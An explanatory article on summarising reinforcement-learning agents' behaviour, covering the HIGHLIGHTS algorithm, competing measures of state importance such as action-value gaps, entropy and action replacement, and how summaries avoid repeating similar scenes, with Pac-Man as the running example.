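# Summarising a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour by highlighting important states

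## Reinforcement-learning agents and the problem of summarising them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games, drive simulated cars and keep simulated humanoid bodies upright. A trained agent comes with no description of its behaviour, which spans more situations than anyone could look at, and the rule that determines its actions is often encoded in the weights of a neural network. Policy summarisation, also called "strategy summarisation", is one way to address this problem. Software picks a small number of situations from recordings of the agent, and a person studies what the agent did in them. Policy summarisation is part of the field of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*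 (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in this field.

### A Pac-Man agent

The arcade game Pac-Man is a good running example because Amir and Amir (2018) tested their method on a version of it in *HIGHLIGHTS*, the paper that introduced the summary problem. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze, earning 10 points for a regular pellet and 50 for a power pellet. Eating a power pellet also makes the ghosts edible for a limited time, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points. At other times, a ghost that catches Pac-Man eats him. The ghosts chase Pac-Man with 80% probability and otherwise move at random.

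A *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where Pac-Man and the ghosts are, which pellets remain, and how long the ghosts will stay edible. An *action* is one of the agent's available moves, here at most four (left, right, up, down). After each action, the game passes to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, the points it has just scored. Since the ghosts move partly at random, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of such a task.

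The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A *trace* is a record of every state and action as the agent runs, $(s_1,a_1),(s_2,a_2),\dots$, and an *episode* is one game from start to finish.

One more quantity matters for everything that follows. The *action value*, or Q-value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction with a ghost just to his left and a power pellet just to his right. Going right brings 50 points, probably a ghost or two, and a game that continues. Going left gets him eaten. The action values might be 900 for right and 10 for left. In an empty corridor with every ghost far away, they might be 620 and 610, because the agent can turn round later and lose almost nothing. (The numbers are invented, but gaps of this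 kind are the raw material for the usual scores of how important a state is.)

Amir and Amir's agents computed action values as a weighted sum of seven features of the situation, $Q(s,a)=\omega_0+\sum_i \omega_i f_i(s,a)$. A reader who knew all eight weights, including the constant $\omega_0$, would still struggle to predict how the agent handles two ghosts closing in on a corner. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) make the general point in *Agent Strategy Summarization* that people find it hard to work out a system's actual behaviour from its design, so it makes sense to show them the behaviour.

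### What a viewer misses by watching or by reading scores

A summary cannot show everything an agent does in every possible state. In *Search*, a set of university lecture slides, Stone and Zhu count the states of a small Pac-Man board. Pac-Man has 120 possible positions, each of 30 pellets is present or gone, each of two ghosts has 12 possible positions, and there are four directions to face. The product, $120 \times 2^{30} \times 12^2 \times 4$, exceeds 74 trillion. At one state per second, a viewer would need more than two million years to see them all.

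Amir and Amir have two objections to simply watching an agent play until time runs out. Much of what an agent does is dull (a self-driving car may sit in traffic for an hour), and people who face a long recording stop paying attention or give up, so they may miss the important states.

Clips from the start of an agent's play can also mislead people. Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, which averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants then saw clips of two agents and chose which one should play on their behalf. Clips from the start of play misled them most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early on. One participant complained that it "made some risky turns which will end his play" before the weaker agent's.

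Average scores are enough to rank these three agents, since they determined which answers counted as correct, but they don't show how an agent plays. Eating four ghosts earns as many points as eating 80 regular pellets, so an agent that hunts ghosts and one that avoids them can end with the same score. A person who must decide when to take over the controls needs to know which kind of agent is playing.

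Averages also hide rare events. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied an agent trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Even if each fall reduced that episode's reward to zero, the average would drop by less than a thousandth of one percent, and someone who watched 1,000 episodes would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a fall. In general, being confident that a failure rate is below $\epsilon$ requires at least $1/\epsilon$ random test episodes. A carmaker that accepts at most one at-fault crash per 100 million miles would therefore need at least 100 million miles of test driving.

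Summaries solve only part of this problem. They can show a decisive moment that a viewer would otherwise have to watch hours of play to find, but only if it happened during the recording. Amir and Amir built each summary from 50 simulated games. At the humanoid's failure rate, the chance that 50 episodes contain even one failure is about 1 in 2,200. Failures that rare call for an active search. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on failures from earlier, less capable versions of the agent, then tested the final version from the starting positions with the highest predicted risk. Across five agents, this took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing.

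### Choosing k clips

Amir and Amir state the summary problem as follows. Given traces of an agent, choose a set

$$T=\langle t_1,\dots,t_k\rangle$$

in which each clip (they use the word "trajectory") consists of $l$ consecutive states with the actions taken in them:

$$\langle (s_i,a_i),\dots,(s_{i+l-1},a_{i+l-1})\rangle.$$

The number of clips, $k$, is the *budget*, which represents the time and mental effort that the viewer can spare. In the Pac-Man experiments $k$ was 5 and $l$ was 40, so a viewer judged each agent on 200 state-action pairs. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) repeats this definition of the budget almost word for word, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also uses it.

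The summaries use clips, even though $k$ single frames would be much quicker to review, because an action often makes no sense without what surrounds it. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car, where one second of driving reveals very little. Similarly, a still of Pac-Man moving away from a power pellet with a ghost nearby looks like a mistake, but the next twenty steps may show him drawing the ghosts in, doubling back for the pellet and eating them. Viewers do notice this skill, which no single frame can show. One participant praised a summary for showing "how good they were at leading the ghosts."

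Adding context makes each clip longer, though, so a summary of fixed length can include fewer clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared several kinds of noteworthy moment. Most of its clips ran for 21 steps, or about five seconds, and clips of whole sequences ran for up to 80 steps. These lengths are design choices, since the definition does not specify them.

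The definition doesn't specify what makes a summary good, either. Any five clips satisfy it, including the misleading five from the start of play. A trace of 10,000 steps contains 9,961 clips of 40 steps, which makes roughly $8\times10^{17}$ different sets of five. So the problem needs a criterion for a good summary and a way to search without trying every set.

Several criteria compete for the budget:

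- *importance*: how much hangs on the choice of action in a state;
- *frequency*: how often the agent meets the state;
- *diversity*: how much the chosen states differ from one another;
- *usefulness for prediction*: how well the summary allows someone to work out what the agent does elsewhere, the criterion that Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, pursued.

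A summary with room for five clips has to trade off importance, frequency and diversity. Five narrow escapes from ghosts may all be important but look the same, while five frequent states may just show Pac-Man moving down corridors. Amir and Amir put importance first in their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, and added diversity in a variant.

In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) also suggest fixing a requirement, such as coverage of the state space, instead of a budget, and looking for the smallest summary that meets it. A fixed budget suits a viewer with only ten minutes, but a fixed requirement seems better for an inspector who should see every kind of situation before approving the agent, however long that takes.

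### Representing, extracting and presenting states

Summarising an agent involves more than selecting important states. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed a three-part framework in 2018 and added detail to it in 2019, and Saulières still used it to introduce policy summaries in 2026.

The first part is *world-state representation*, or how to describe a state so that a person can take it in. An agent's internal description may be huge, or may combine factors that no human would. In the 2019 paper's example, a search-and-rescue robot works from raw sensor readings as well as a map. Domain experts might reduce all this to the map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. This helps the viewer and leaves fewer states to sort through in the selection step. Even in Pac-Man, where anyone can read the screen, showing the full picture can mislead. Amir and Amir's agents chose their moves from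 seven features, so a viewer who sees the whole screen may credit an agent with noticing things not covered by those features.

*Intelligent state extraction* takes in the agent's policy and selects a short, prioritised list of states, with the agent's action in each. Amir and colleagues expect the right selection criterion to depend on the viewer's goal. Someone choosing between two rescue robots gains most from seeing situations in which the robots act differently, while an operator worried about a robot's blind spots should see the states where a mistake would have serious consequences. Most research on summaries has focused on state extraction. In the literature up to 2024, Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy with sequences of states and actions, and eight that use individual states with a large effect on the agent's behaviour.

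The last part is the *strategy summary interface*, which shows the viewer the result. In the 2019 paper, the extraction step returns single state-action pairs, and short video clips are introduced only at the interface stage, as a suitable format for agents with a physical body. An agent that gives investment advice has no physical behaviour to film, so plots of market trends with its action beside them would work better. Amir and colleagues also want viewers to be able to steer the summary, by asking for the riskiest situations or by describing a rescue scenario and asking what the robot would do in it.

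More recent work replaces video with text. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, object that clips leave viewers to infer an agent's intent. Their system converts each step of the traces into a line of text and has a large language model write a prose summary of the whole. In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the prose to clips, and participants recognised policies from it at least as well. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a language model used naively can produce a fluent description of behaviour that the agent does not have. Clips avoid this kind of error because even an unrepresentative clip records something the agent did.

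### Global and local explanation

A policy summary is a *global explanation*, which means it explains the whole policy. A *local explanation* covers one decision, or decisions in one neighbourhood of states. Amir and colleagues give the example of an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation would say why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A global summary would show patients in a range of conditions and the treatment that the agent would assign to each. People usually ask for a local explanation after a decision has surprised them, whereas a summary is meant to prepare them before the agent acts.

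Some questions fall between explaining a single decision and explaining a whole policy. "Why did the agent lose this game?", for example, is about one stretch of play, and Saulières puts explanations of particular sequences in a separate class. A summary is also global in its aim more than in its content, since someone who has watched five clips has seen only five short episodes of behaviour and must extrapolate to the trillions of other states.

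The best-known local explanation for agents that work from images is the *saliency map*, an overlay showing which parts of the input most influenced one decision. For a Pac-Man agent, it might highlight the corridor ahead and the nearest ghost. Huber and colleagues, who added saliency maps to the clips in a summary, regard the two as complementary. A map of one frame shows what the agent relied on there but not how it acts in other situations. Clips show its behaviour, such as Pac-Man turning away from the ghost, without revealing whether the ghost influenced the move.

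## Measures of how important a single state is

Amir and Amir use driving to illustrate why some states are more important than others. A missed turn in a city hardly matters if the next turn leads to the destination just as quickly, but a missed motorway exit can cause a long delay. Researchers turn this idea into a score by comparing the best action with other actions, but they differ on which other actions to use.

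### Three gaps between action values

HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap between the best and the worst action value:

$$I_{\text{worst}}(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\min_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

This measure comes from research in which one agent teaches another. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, had the student ask for advice. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had the teacher decide when to advise but limited how often it could, so the advice had to go to the states where it would help most. They found that the same amount of advice affected learning differently depending on when the teacher gave it. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* describes their teacher as continuously monitoring the student's decisions. Picking moments for advice is therefore much the same problem as picking clips from a trace, and Amir and Amir adopted the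 measure.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average action value instead of the worst. Their score shows how much worse the agent would do, on average, by acting at random for one step:

$$I_{\text{avg}}(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\bar Q^\pi(s),$$

where $\bar Q^\pi(s)$ is the average value of all the actions available in the state. Huber and colleagues subtract the second-highest value:

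$$I_{\text{second}}(s)=\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\operatorname*{second\,highest}_a Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The choice matters a great deal. Here are three invented states with four actions each:

| Score | State A: (10, 9, 9, −20) | State B: (10, −2, −2, −2) | State C: (10, 10, −15, −15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 30 | 12 | 25 |
| Best minus average | 8 | 9 | 12.5 |
| Best minus second-best | 1 | 12 | 0 |

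Each score puts a different state first. The reason is easier to see from what the agent would lose by swapping its best action for another. In A, the loss is 1, 1 or 30. In B, it is 12 whatever the agent does instead. In C, it is 0, 25 or 25. Best-minus-worst is the largest of these losses, so it finds states where a disaster is possible. Best-minus-second is the smallest, so it finds states where only one action will do. Best-minus-average is the expected loss from choosing among all four actions at random. (The four include the best action itself, which is why B scores 9 rather than 12.)

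In Pac-Man, state A could be a junction with three safe exits and a ghost in the fourth. A viewer worried about disasters may want to see the agent avoid that ghost, but even a random player would avoid it three times out of four. B is a trap with one way out, so a correct move there is better evidence of skill. In C, half the moves are terrible, but the agent has two equally good escapes.

Amir and Amir also suggest using the variance of the action values. That would give 161.5 for A, 156.25 for C and 27 for B, so A and C would be almost equal.

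### How the gaps go wrong

Best-minus-worst worked on a version of Pac-Man with four actions, but Huber and colleagues found that it did not work well on the Atari version, which has nine: the four directions, four diagonals and doing nothing. When they counted how often their three agents chose each action, two were clearly biased against certain actions. A deep Q-network, the type of neural network they used, outputs a value for every action, but training corrects only the values of actions that the agent tries, so a neglected action can keep an arbitrarily low value.

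The empty corridor from earlier has action values of 620 and 610. If the network also outputs −300 for a diagonal that the agent has hardly ever tried, the corridor's best-minus-worst score jumps from 10 to 920. The junction beside the ghost, with values of 900 and 10, scores only 890, so the empty corridor would replace it in the summary. Best-minus-average is less affected, because one bad value out of nine counts for only a ninth of the average. Best-minus-second ignores low values. Wrongly high values can still distort it, but these tend to disappear during training, since the agent tries the actions that look best and learns their actual values.

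The value of the worst action can be useless even when it is accurate. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure, the best action's value minus the worst's, might not make sense in a domain with many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one. For example, a car on an empty motorway can always swerve into the barrier, so the measure would mark every second of the drive as important.

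Best-minus-second has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a decisive choice when two actions are nearly the same. In Atari Pac-Man, "left" and "up-left" are interchangeable in many states. If the best action in state B had such a twin, the values would be (10, 10, −2, −2, −2). Best-minus-second would fall from 12 to 0, even though there is still only one way out of the trap. Best-minus-worst would stay at 12, and best-minus-average would fall to 7.2. Huber and colleagues suspected that overlapping actions caused their trouble with the worst value, but their replacement is also sensitive to overlap. Merging equivalent actions would help, but which ones to merge depends on the state, because "up-left" amounts to "left" in a horizontal corridor and "up" in a vertical one.

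Best-minus-average depends on the list of actions too. Adding two copies of the disastrous action to state A raises its score from 8 to 15.3, although the situation is the same. For best-minus-second, the extreme case is continuous actions, such as steering angles. There is always another angle almost identical to the best one, so the gap shrinks towards zero as the options become finer. Huang and colleagues divide continuous actions into a limited number of options before computing their average.

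All three scores also depend on what the agent has learned. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous will give similar values to moving towards one and moving away, so the junction will get a low score. Amir and Amir warn that poor agents may fail to recognise states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the scores of several agents.

A badly chosen reward causes a similar problem in an agent that has learned well. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio trained agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. One agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, while the others lost 200. Over 2,000 test games with three lives each, it never died in the river, but cars hit it 3,604 times. Its largest value gaps are probably at the water's edge, so a summary based on them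 could miss its real weakness, crossing the road.

### Critical states and policy entropy

Huang and colleagues call a state *critical* if its best-minus-average score exceeds a threshold $t$. The threshold is in units of reward, so it does not carry over between tasks, or even between agents whose rewards are scaled differently. For example, Huber and colleagues divided the game's rewards by ten for one of their agents, which makes every such score ten times smaller without changing the order of the states.

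A second definition needs no action values. It applies to a policy that gives each action a probability, and it uses the *entropy* of those probabilities, a measure of how random the agent's choice is:

$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\pi(a|s).$$

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action. With four actions, it reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when all four are equally likely. Huang and colleagues count a state as critical if the entropy falls below a threshold, because they take a strong preference for a few actions as a sign that the choice matters there.

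This works only if the agent acts more randomly when the choice does not matter, and ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no reason to. An agent trained only to maximise reward may learn to take the action worth 620 over the one worth 610 every time. Its entropy is then zero in the empty corridor as well as beside the ghost, and every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used *maximum-entropy* training, which also rewards the agent for acting randomly. The agent maximises

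$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal H_t\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathcal H_t$ is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. The agent learns to act randomly where this costs little and deliberately where it would cost a lot.

The entropy ranking depends on $\alpha$, a training setting, so the choice of $\alpha$ can change which states appear in the summary. A fully trained maximum-entropy agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=1$, the entropies of states A, B and C are 0.98, almost 0 and 0.69. B has the lowest entropy, so it is the most critical, as it is under best-minus-second. With $\alpha=10$, the entropies are 1.17, 1.21 and 0.96, so C is the most critical and B the least.

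Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can receive the entropy bonus without behaving randomly. Some environments clip out-of-range actions. If steering commands must lie between −1 and 1, commands of 3, 5 and 9 all become 1. A policy that picks among them at random has high entropy, but the car always turns hard right.

Because importance reflects the agent's own judgement, Huang and colleagues also compare the states that the agent treats as critical with those that a person considers critical. If a self-driving car treats stopping at an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, this is a *false positive*, which suggests that the car has learned something wrong about the task. A red light that the car does not treat as critical is a *false negative*. A person supervising the car should be ready to take control in such a state, but can leave the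 car alone in critical states where it has already shown the right action.

False negatives are harder to spot in a short summary. If none of five clips shows a red light, the car may not treat red lights as critical, or other states may have scored higher.

### Frequency, certainty and value

Some states are worth seeing even though the agent's choice makes no difference. If ghosts have trapped Pac-Man from both sides, all his actions may have the same very low value, which makes all three gaps zero. A viewer would still want to know that the agent gets into such traps.

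Sequeira and Gervasio's framework is based on *interestingness elements*, which are properties of an agent's experience that may help people understand its abilities and limits. The simplest is frequency. The program counts how often the agent visits each state, $n(s)$, and how often it takes each action there, $n(s,a)$, then picks out the most and least common situations. Common states show typical behaviour, while rare ones may be states the agent has not explored enough or has learned to avoid because they led to very bad outcomes.

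To measure *execution certainty*, Sequeira and Gervasio estimate the probability of each action as $\hat\pi(a|s)=n(s,a)/n(s)$ and divide the entropy by its maximum, $\ln|\mathcal A|$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions:

$$\xi(s)=-\frac{\sum_a\hat\pi(a|s)\ln\hat\pi(a|s)}{\ln|\mathcal A|}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. An agent that took one of four actions 97 times out of 100 and the others once each scores 0.12, while one that took each action 25 times scores 1. Huang and colleagues look only for low entropy, but Sequeira and Gervasio find both extremes useful. Low scores show what the agent has learned well, and high scores show where it may need more training or a person's help. Including counts from the training period also reveals situations that the agent found hard to learn.

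The framework also uses the value of a state, $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$. A state is a *local maximum* if its value is at least as high as that of every state the agent has been observed to reach from it in one step, and a *local minimum* if its value is no higher than that of any of them. Winning a game is a typical maximum, and minima are situations the agent should leave. Sequeira and Gervasio build a graph of the observed moves between states, weight each move by its estimated probability, and search for a likely path from a minimum to a high-value maximum. The resulting clip shows how the agent recovers from a bad situation, which can take many steps, none of them decisive on its own.

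### Testing importance by replacing the action

Action values are predictions and may be wrong. A more direct test of a state's importance is to replace the agent's action there and measure how the reward changes.

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) adapts a technique for finding bugs in programs, which treats a line of code as suspicious if it runs more often in failed tests than in successful ones. The method runs the agent many times, replacing some of its choices with a simple *default action*, usually repeating the previous action. The first time the agent reaches a state in a run, the method decides at random whether to use the default action there, and it keeps to that decision if the state comes up again in the same run. A run passes if it meets a chosen condition, such as scoring more than $X$ points. If the default action is used in a state much more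 often in failed runs than in successful ones, the method counts the agent's own decision there as important.

One of the four scores is Tarantula. Suppose 50 successful and 50 failed runs pass through a junction, and the default replaced the agent's action there in 10 of the successful runs and 40 of the failed ones. The shares are 0.2 and 0.8, and the score is the failed runs' share divided by the sum of both, $0.8/(0.8+0.2)=0.8$. If the default had replaced the action in 25 runs of each kind, the score would be 0.5, which means that replacing it made no visible difference to the outcome.

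Pouget and colleagues tested their rankings by letting the agent follow its policy only in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole balanced, the agent recovered 90% of its original reward when it followed its policy in 31% of states, which made up 22% of its steps. With states ranked at random, it needed 65% of states and 69% of steps. The most important decisions came when the pole was close to falling, although it spent more time near the centre.

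The Atari results are weaker. In six of 23 games, the agent never got back to 90% of its reward. In 13 of the other 17, it reached 90% only by using its own policy on more than 80% of its steps. In *Demon Attack*, for example, 20% of the states were enough, but they accounted for 98% of the steps. Pouget and colleagues attribute part of the problem to too few test runs, which left many states without a ranking. Their choice of default mattered less, since a random action gave similar or slightly worse results.

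They also compared a strong CartPole policy with a weak one and found that the two agreed on 80% of actions in the top 10% of states. The weak policy had already learned the most important decisions, and most of the differences were in lower-ranked states. A summary of only important states could therefore make two agents look more alike than they are. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) continued this work and also used repeating the previous action as the default.

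Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network to decide when to replace the agent's action with a random one. This "mask" tries to keep the agent's expected total reward as close as possible to its original level:

$$\min_\theta\;\big|\eta(\text{masked agent})-\eta(\text{original agent})\big|,$$

where $\eta$ is expected total reward and $\theta$ stands for the mask's parameters. The mask must also replace at least a set share of the actions, since otherwise it could succeed by doing nothing. The less likely it is to replace the action in a state, the more important the state. In Pong, the mask leaves the agent alone when the ball is about to reach its paddle and replaces its actions while the ball is flying away. Cheng and colleagues need only the agent's observations and the ability to ask what it would do, so they can score agents whose action values are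 unavailable.

The absolute value in the formula matters for weak agents. A random move is often better than a blunder, so a mask that maximised reward would replace the agent's blunders with random moves and mark those states as unimportant. StateMask penalises any change in reward, so it can mark blunders as important too. Cheng and colleagues tried the reward-maximising version on poorly trained agents and found it less faithful. StateMask still fails when a brilliant move and a blunder occur in the same game, because replacing both may leave the total reward unchanged, so neither appears important.

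Across ten games, the mask changed the agent's total reward by about 5% on average. Cheng and colleagues then tested the rankings by forcing agents to act randomly during the stretches that each method considered most important. Random actions during the stretches StateMask chose changed the reward most in every game, but this test favours StateMask because its mask learned from the effects of random actions. The comparison with earlier work is also imprecise, because the baseline meant to represent the methods of Amir and Amir and of Huang and colleagues scored each state by its value $V(s)$, while both of those methods use gaps between actions.

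Cheng and colleagues attacked a Pong agent on 10% of its steps. The attack lowered the agent's win rate by 85 percentage points with steps chosen by StateMask, 36 points with a score close to best-minus-average, and only 0.4 points with $V(s)$. $V(s)$ may well be highest just after a good shot, when the agent's next few moves hardly matter. In StarCraft II, a much more complex game, the three reductions were 83, 72 and 77 points, but they varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. *RICE* (2024) later reused StateMask's scores to train agents better.

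### Agents without action values

Importance can be estimated even when only a recording is available. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a network to predict an episode's total reward from video, then hides parts of the video to find which states the prediction depends on. This requires no labelled actions, but it tests the effect of changing the predictor's input, not the agent's behaviour. For example, a frame that shows the score might be very useful for prediction even if nothing the agent did at that moment mattered.

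Language-model agents are another case. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. To find out where the husband of the writer Ruth Scurr studied, for example, an agent first has to find out who he is. Shen and colleagues measure the importance of a state by sampling several actions from the agent's policy, letting the agent finish the task after each one, and calculating the standard deviation of the final rewards:

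$$C(s)=\operatorname{std}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[R(\tau_{s,a'})\big],$$

where $\tau_{s,a'}$ is the run that follows from taking action $a'$ in state $s$. After the sampled action, the agent always continues with its most likely output, so later randomness does not affect the score. In 294 states from 70 tasks, over half had almost no effect on the outcome, and about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the highest possible value is 0.5, so these few states came close to deciding the result.

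Running every alternative to the end takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues used entropy as a quicker indicator. They found that important states had higher entropy than unimportant ones, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues assume. The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues' agents learned to act randomly when little was at stake, whereas a search agent without that training may spread its choices because it is unsure what to do. The difference also comes partly from how Shen and colleagues define importance. They sample alternatives from the agent's own policy, so a state where the agent always does the same thing scores zero, even if any other action would be fatal. Their score suits a developer who wants to know where more training could change the outcome, but it misses some states where the agent handles danger correctly, which a viewer may want to see.

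Asking a language model to identify important states takes even fewer resources, but it may find only the obvious ones. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on a game in which an agent walks to a key, picks it up, walks to a door and opens it. The language model identified only the moment the agent picked up the key. The paper's own method, which looks for states where changing the policy would bring the largest gains, also found some of the earlier steps towards the key.

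For robots and other agents with continuous actions, small errors are often more informative than completely different actions. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) trains an adversary to make an agent fail by changing its actions slightly, within a fixed limit. A state is critical if failure is much more likely after such a change than after the expert's action. Fixing the size of the error in advance avoids the problem that best-minus-second has with steering angles.

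All the scores based on action values assume that the agent makes one mistake and then returns to its usual policy. In many games, a single wrong step is easy to undo, so the gaps between action values are small almost everywhere. *Apprentice* (2026) instead measures how many mistakes in a row a player can survive from a given state. For $n$ steps, a simulator does the opposite of what an expert player would do, such as not pressing a key that the expert would press. The expert then takes over for a fixed period. The largest $n$ that the player survives, up to a set maximum, is the state's *slack*, and less slack means a more critical state. Because an expert takes over after the mistakes, a state can have plenty of slack even if a weaker agent would never recover from it.

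## The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm and the problem of repeated scenes

The five states with the highest importance scores in a recording may not make a useful summary, because they could be consecutive steps of the same chase. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses the scores to produce separate clips. Several later studies use the algorithm unchanged or modify one of its steps.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks clips

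The algorithm selects clips while the agent is playing. With the settings that Amir and Amir published, it works like this:

1. The agent takes a step. The program adds the state and action to a buffer that holds the latest 40 steps, and drops the oldest.
2. The program computes the state's best-minus-worst importance.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place whatever its score. If the summary is full, the state gets in only by scoring higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which it replaces.
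4. After accepting a state, the program waits 50 steps before it considers another.
5. Ten steps after accepting a state, the program copies the buffer into the summary. The clip therefore shows 29 steps before the chosen state, the state itself and 10 steps after it.
6. The program repeats all this until the agent has played 50 games.

The clips sit in a *priority queue*, a data structure that gives quick access to its lowest-scoring item, so each new state needs only one comparison. The program stores at most 240 states, 40 in the buffer and 200 in the summary. Amir and Amir chose this "online" design because it saves time and memory and can run during the agent's training with no extra overhead.

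The 50-step wait stops clips from overlapping. If the program picks two states exactly 50 steps apart, ten unseen steps separate their clips. These settings suit Pac-Man but not every task. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of *From Actions to Words*, summarised agents that had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. One agent's episodes averaged about 20 steps, so a 40-step clip would usually have been longer than the whole episode. The paper used 20 highlights from 300 episodes, with a context length of only five.

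However, the wait can make HIGHLIGHTS miss the most important part of a scene. Suppose the summary is full, its lowest score is 100, and a ghost closes in on Pac-Man over 20 steps while the importance climbs from 110 to 890. HIGHLIGHTS accepts the first of these states and ignores the rest. The clip ends ten steps later, possibly before the escape. The program also records the clip's score as 110, so a later state that scores 111 may replace it.

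The published pseudo-code never resets the buffer or the countdown between games, so if a game ends four steps after a chosen state, the last six steps of the clip come from the start of the next game.

### Why the same scene can appear five times

Without the wait, HIGHLIGHTS would end up with the $k$ highest-scoring states it had met. These are also the states that maximise

$$F(S)=\sum_{s\in S} I(s)\quad\text{subject to } |S|\le k,$$

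where $S$ is the set of chosen states and $I(s)$ is the importance of each. An objective like this, a plain sum of separate scores, is *modular*. A state adds the same amount to the total whatever else is in the summary, so a fifth copy of a scene is worth as much as the first.

Suppose the agent escapes from the same corner in five different games, with importance scores of 890, 885, 880, 875 and 870. In another game, it lures the ghosts towards a power pellet and eats them, and the most important state there scores 400. The five escapes add up to 4,400, and swapping the last one for the hunt would lower the total to 3,930. HIGHLIGHTS therefore shows the corner five times, and the viewer never learns that the agent can hunt.

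The 50-step wait doesn't help here, because it only separates clips in time. Pac-Man can return to the corner 50 steps later or in the next game. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their algorithm can produce repetitive summaries when the most important situations tend to be similar.

Repeated scenes can be useful. Five escapes out of five are better evidence of a reliable skill than one escape, and a viewer who sees each scene only once can't tell common events from rare ones. Amir and Amir suggest that summaries should also convey how likely each state is, so that viewers don't give single events too much or too little weight. A caption stating how many times a scene occurred would do this without using four more clips.

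Some methods reduce repetition with simple rules. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) used a baseline that showed the ten states with the lowest entropy, with at most one from each trajectory. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which summarises disagreements between two agents, rejects clips that begin or end in the same state, or that share more than a set number of states. These rules need no measure of similarity, but they miss near-repeats. In Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts move partly at random, so two escapes from the same corner may have no states in common.

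### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

Amir and Amir's own remedy is HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that changes only the comparison in step 3. When the summary is full, the program finds the clip whose chosen state is most similar to the new state, and replaces that clip if the new state is more important. A hunt that scores 400 no longer has to compete on importance with every escape from the corner. Once in the summary, it can be replaced only by a more important state that is more similar to it than to any other state there. With these summaries, participants were better at telling the two weakest Pac-Man agents apart.

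The result depends on the order in which the agent meets the states. Take a summary with room for two states, and three candidates on a line:

| Position | Importance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 |

Positions 0 and 1 are nearly the same scene, and position 10 is a different one. (The example ignores the 50-step wait.)

If the agent meets the states in the order 0, 1, 10, the first two fill the summary. The state at 10 is closest to the one at 1, and the program rejects it because its importance is 4 and the other's is 6. The summary then shows the same scene twice. If the order is 10, 0, 1, the first two again fill the summary. The state at 1 is closest to the one at 0 and replaces it, because its importance is 6 and the other's is 5. The summary now holds the states at 10 and 1, so it shows both scenes, even though the agent and the states are the same.

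This happens because the rule doesn't check for similarity while the summary is filling up, and because it later compares a new scene with the most similar one in the summary, however different the two are. The program compares position 10 with position 1, nine units away, because nothing closer is available. A new scene can therefore lose its place to an old one that looks nothing like it.

Clips can also become closer together as the algorithm replaces them. Suppose a state at position 6 with importance 7 is added to the better summary, 10 and 1. It replaces 10 because it is slightly closer to 10 than to 1. A state at position 4 with importance 8 then replaces the one at 6, leaving the states in the summary three units apart instead of nine.

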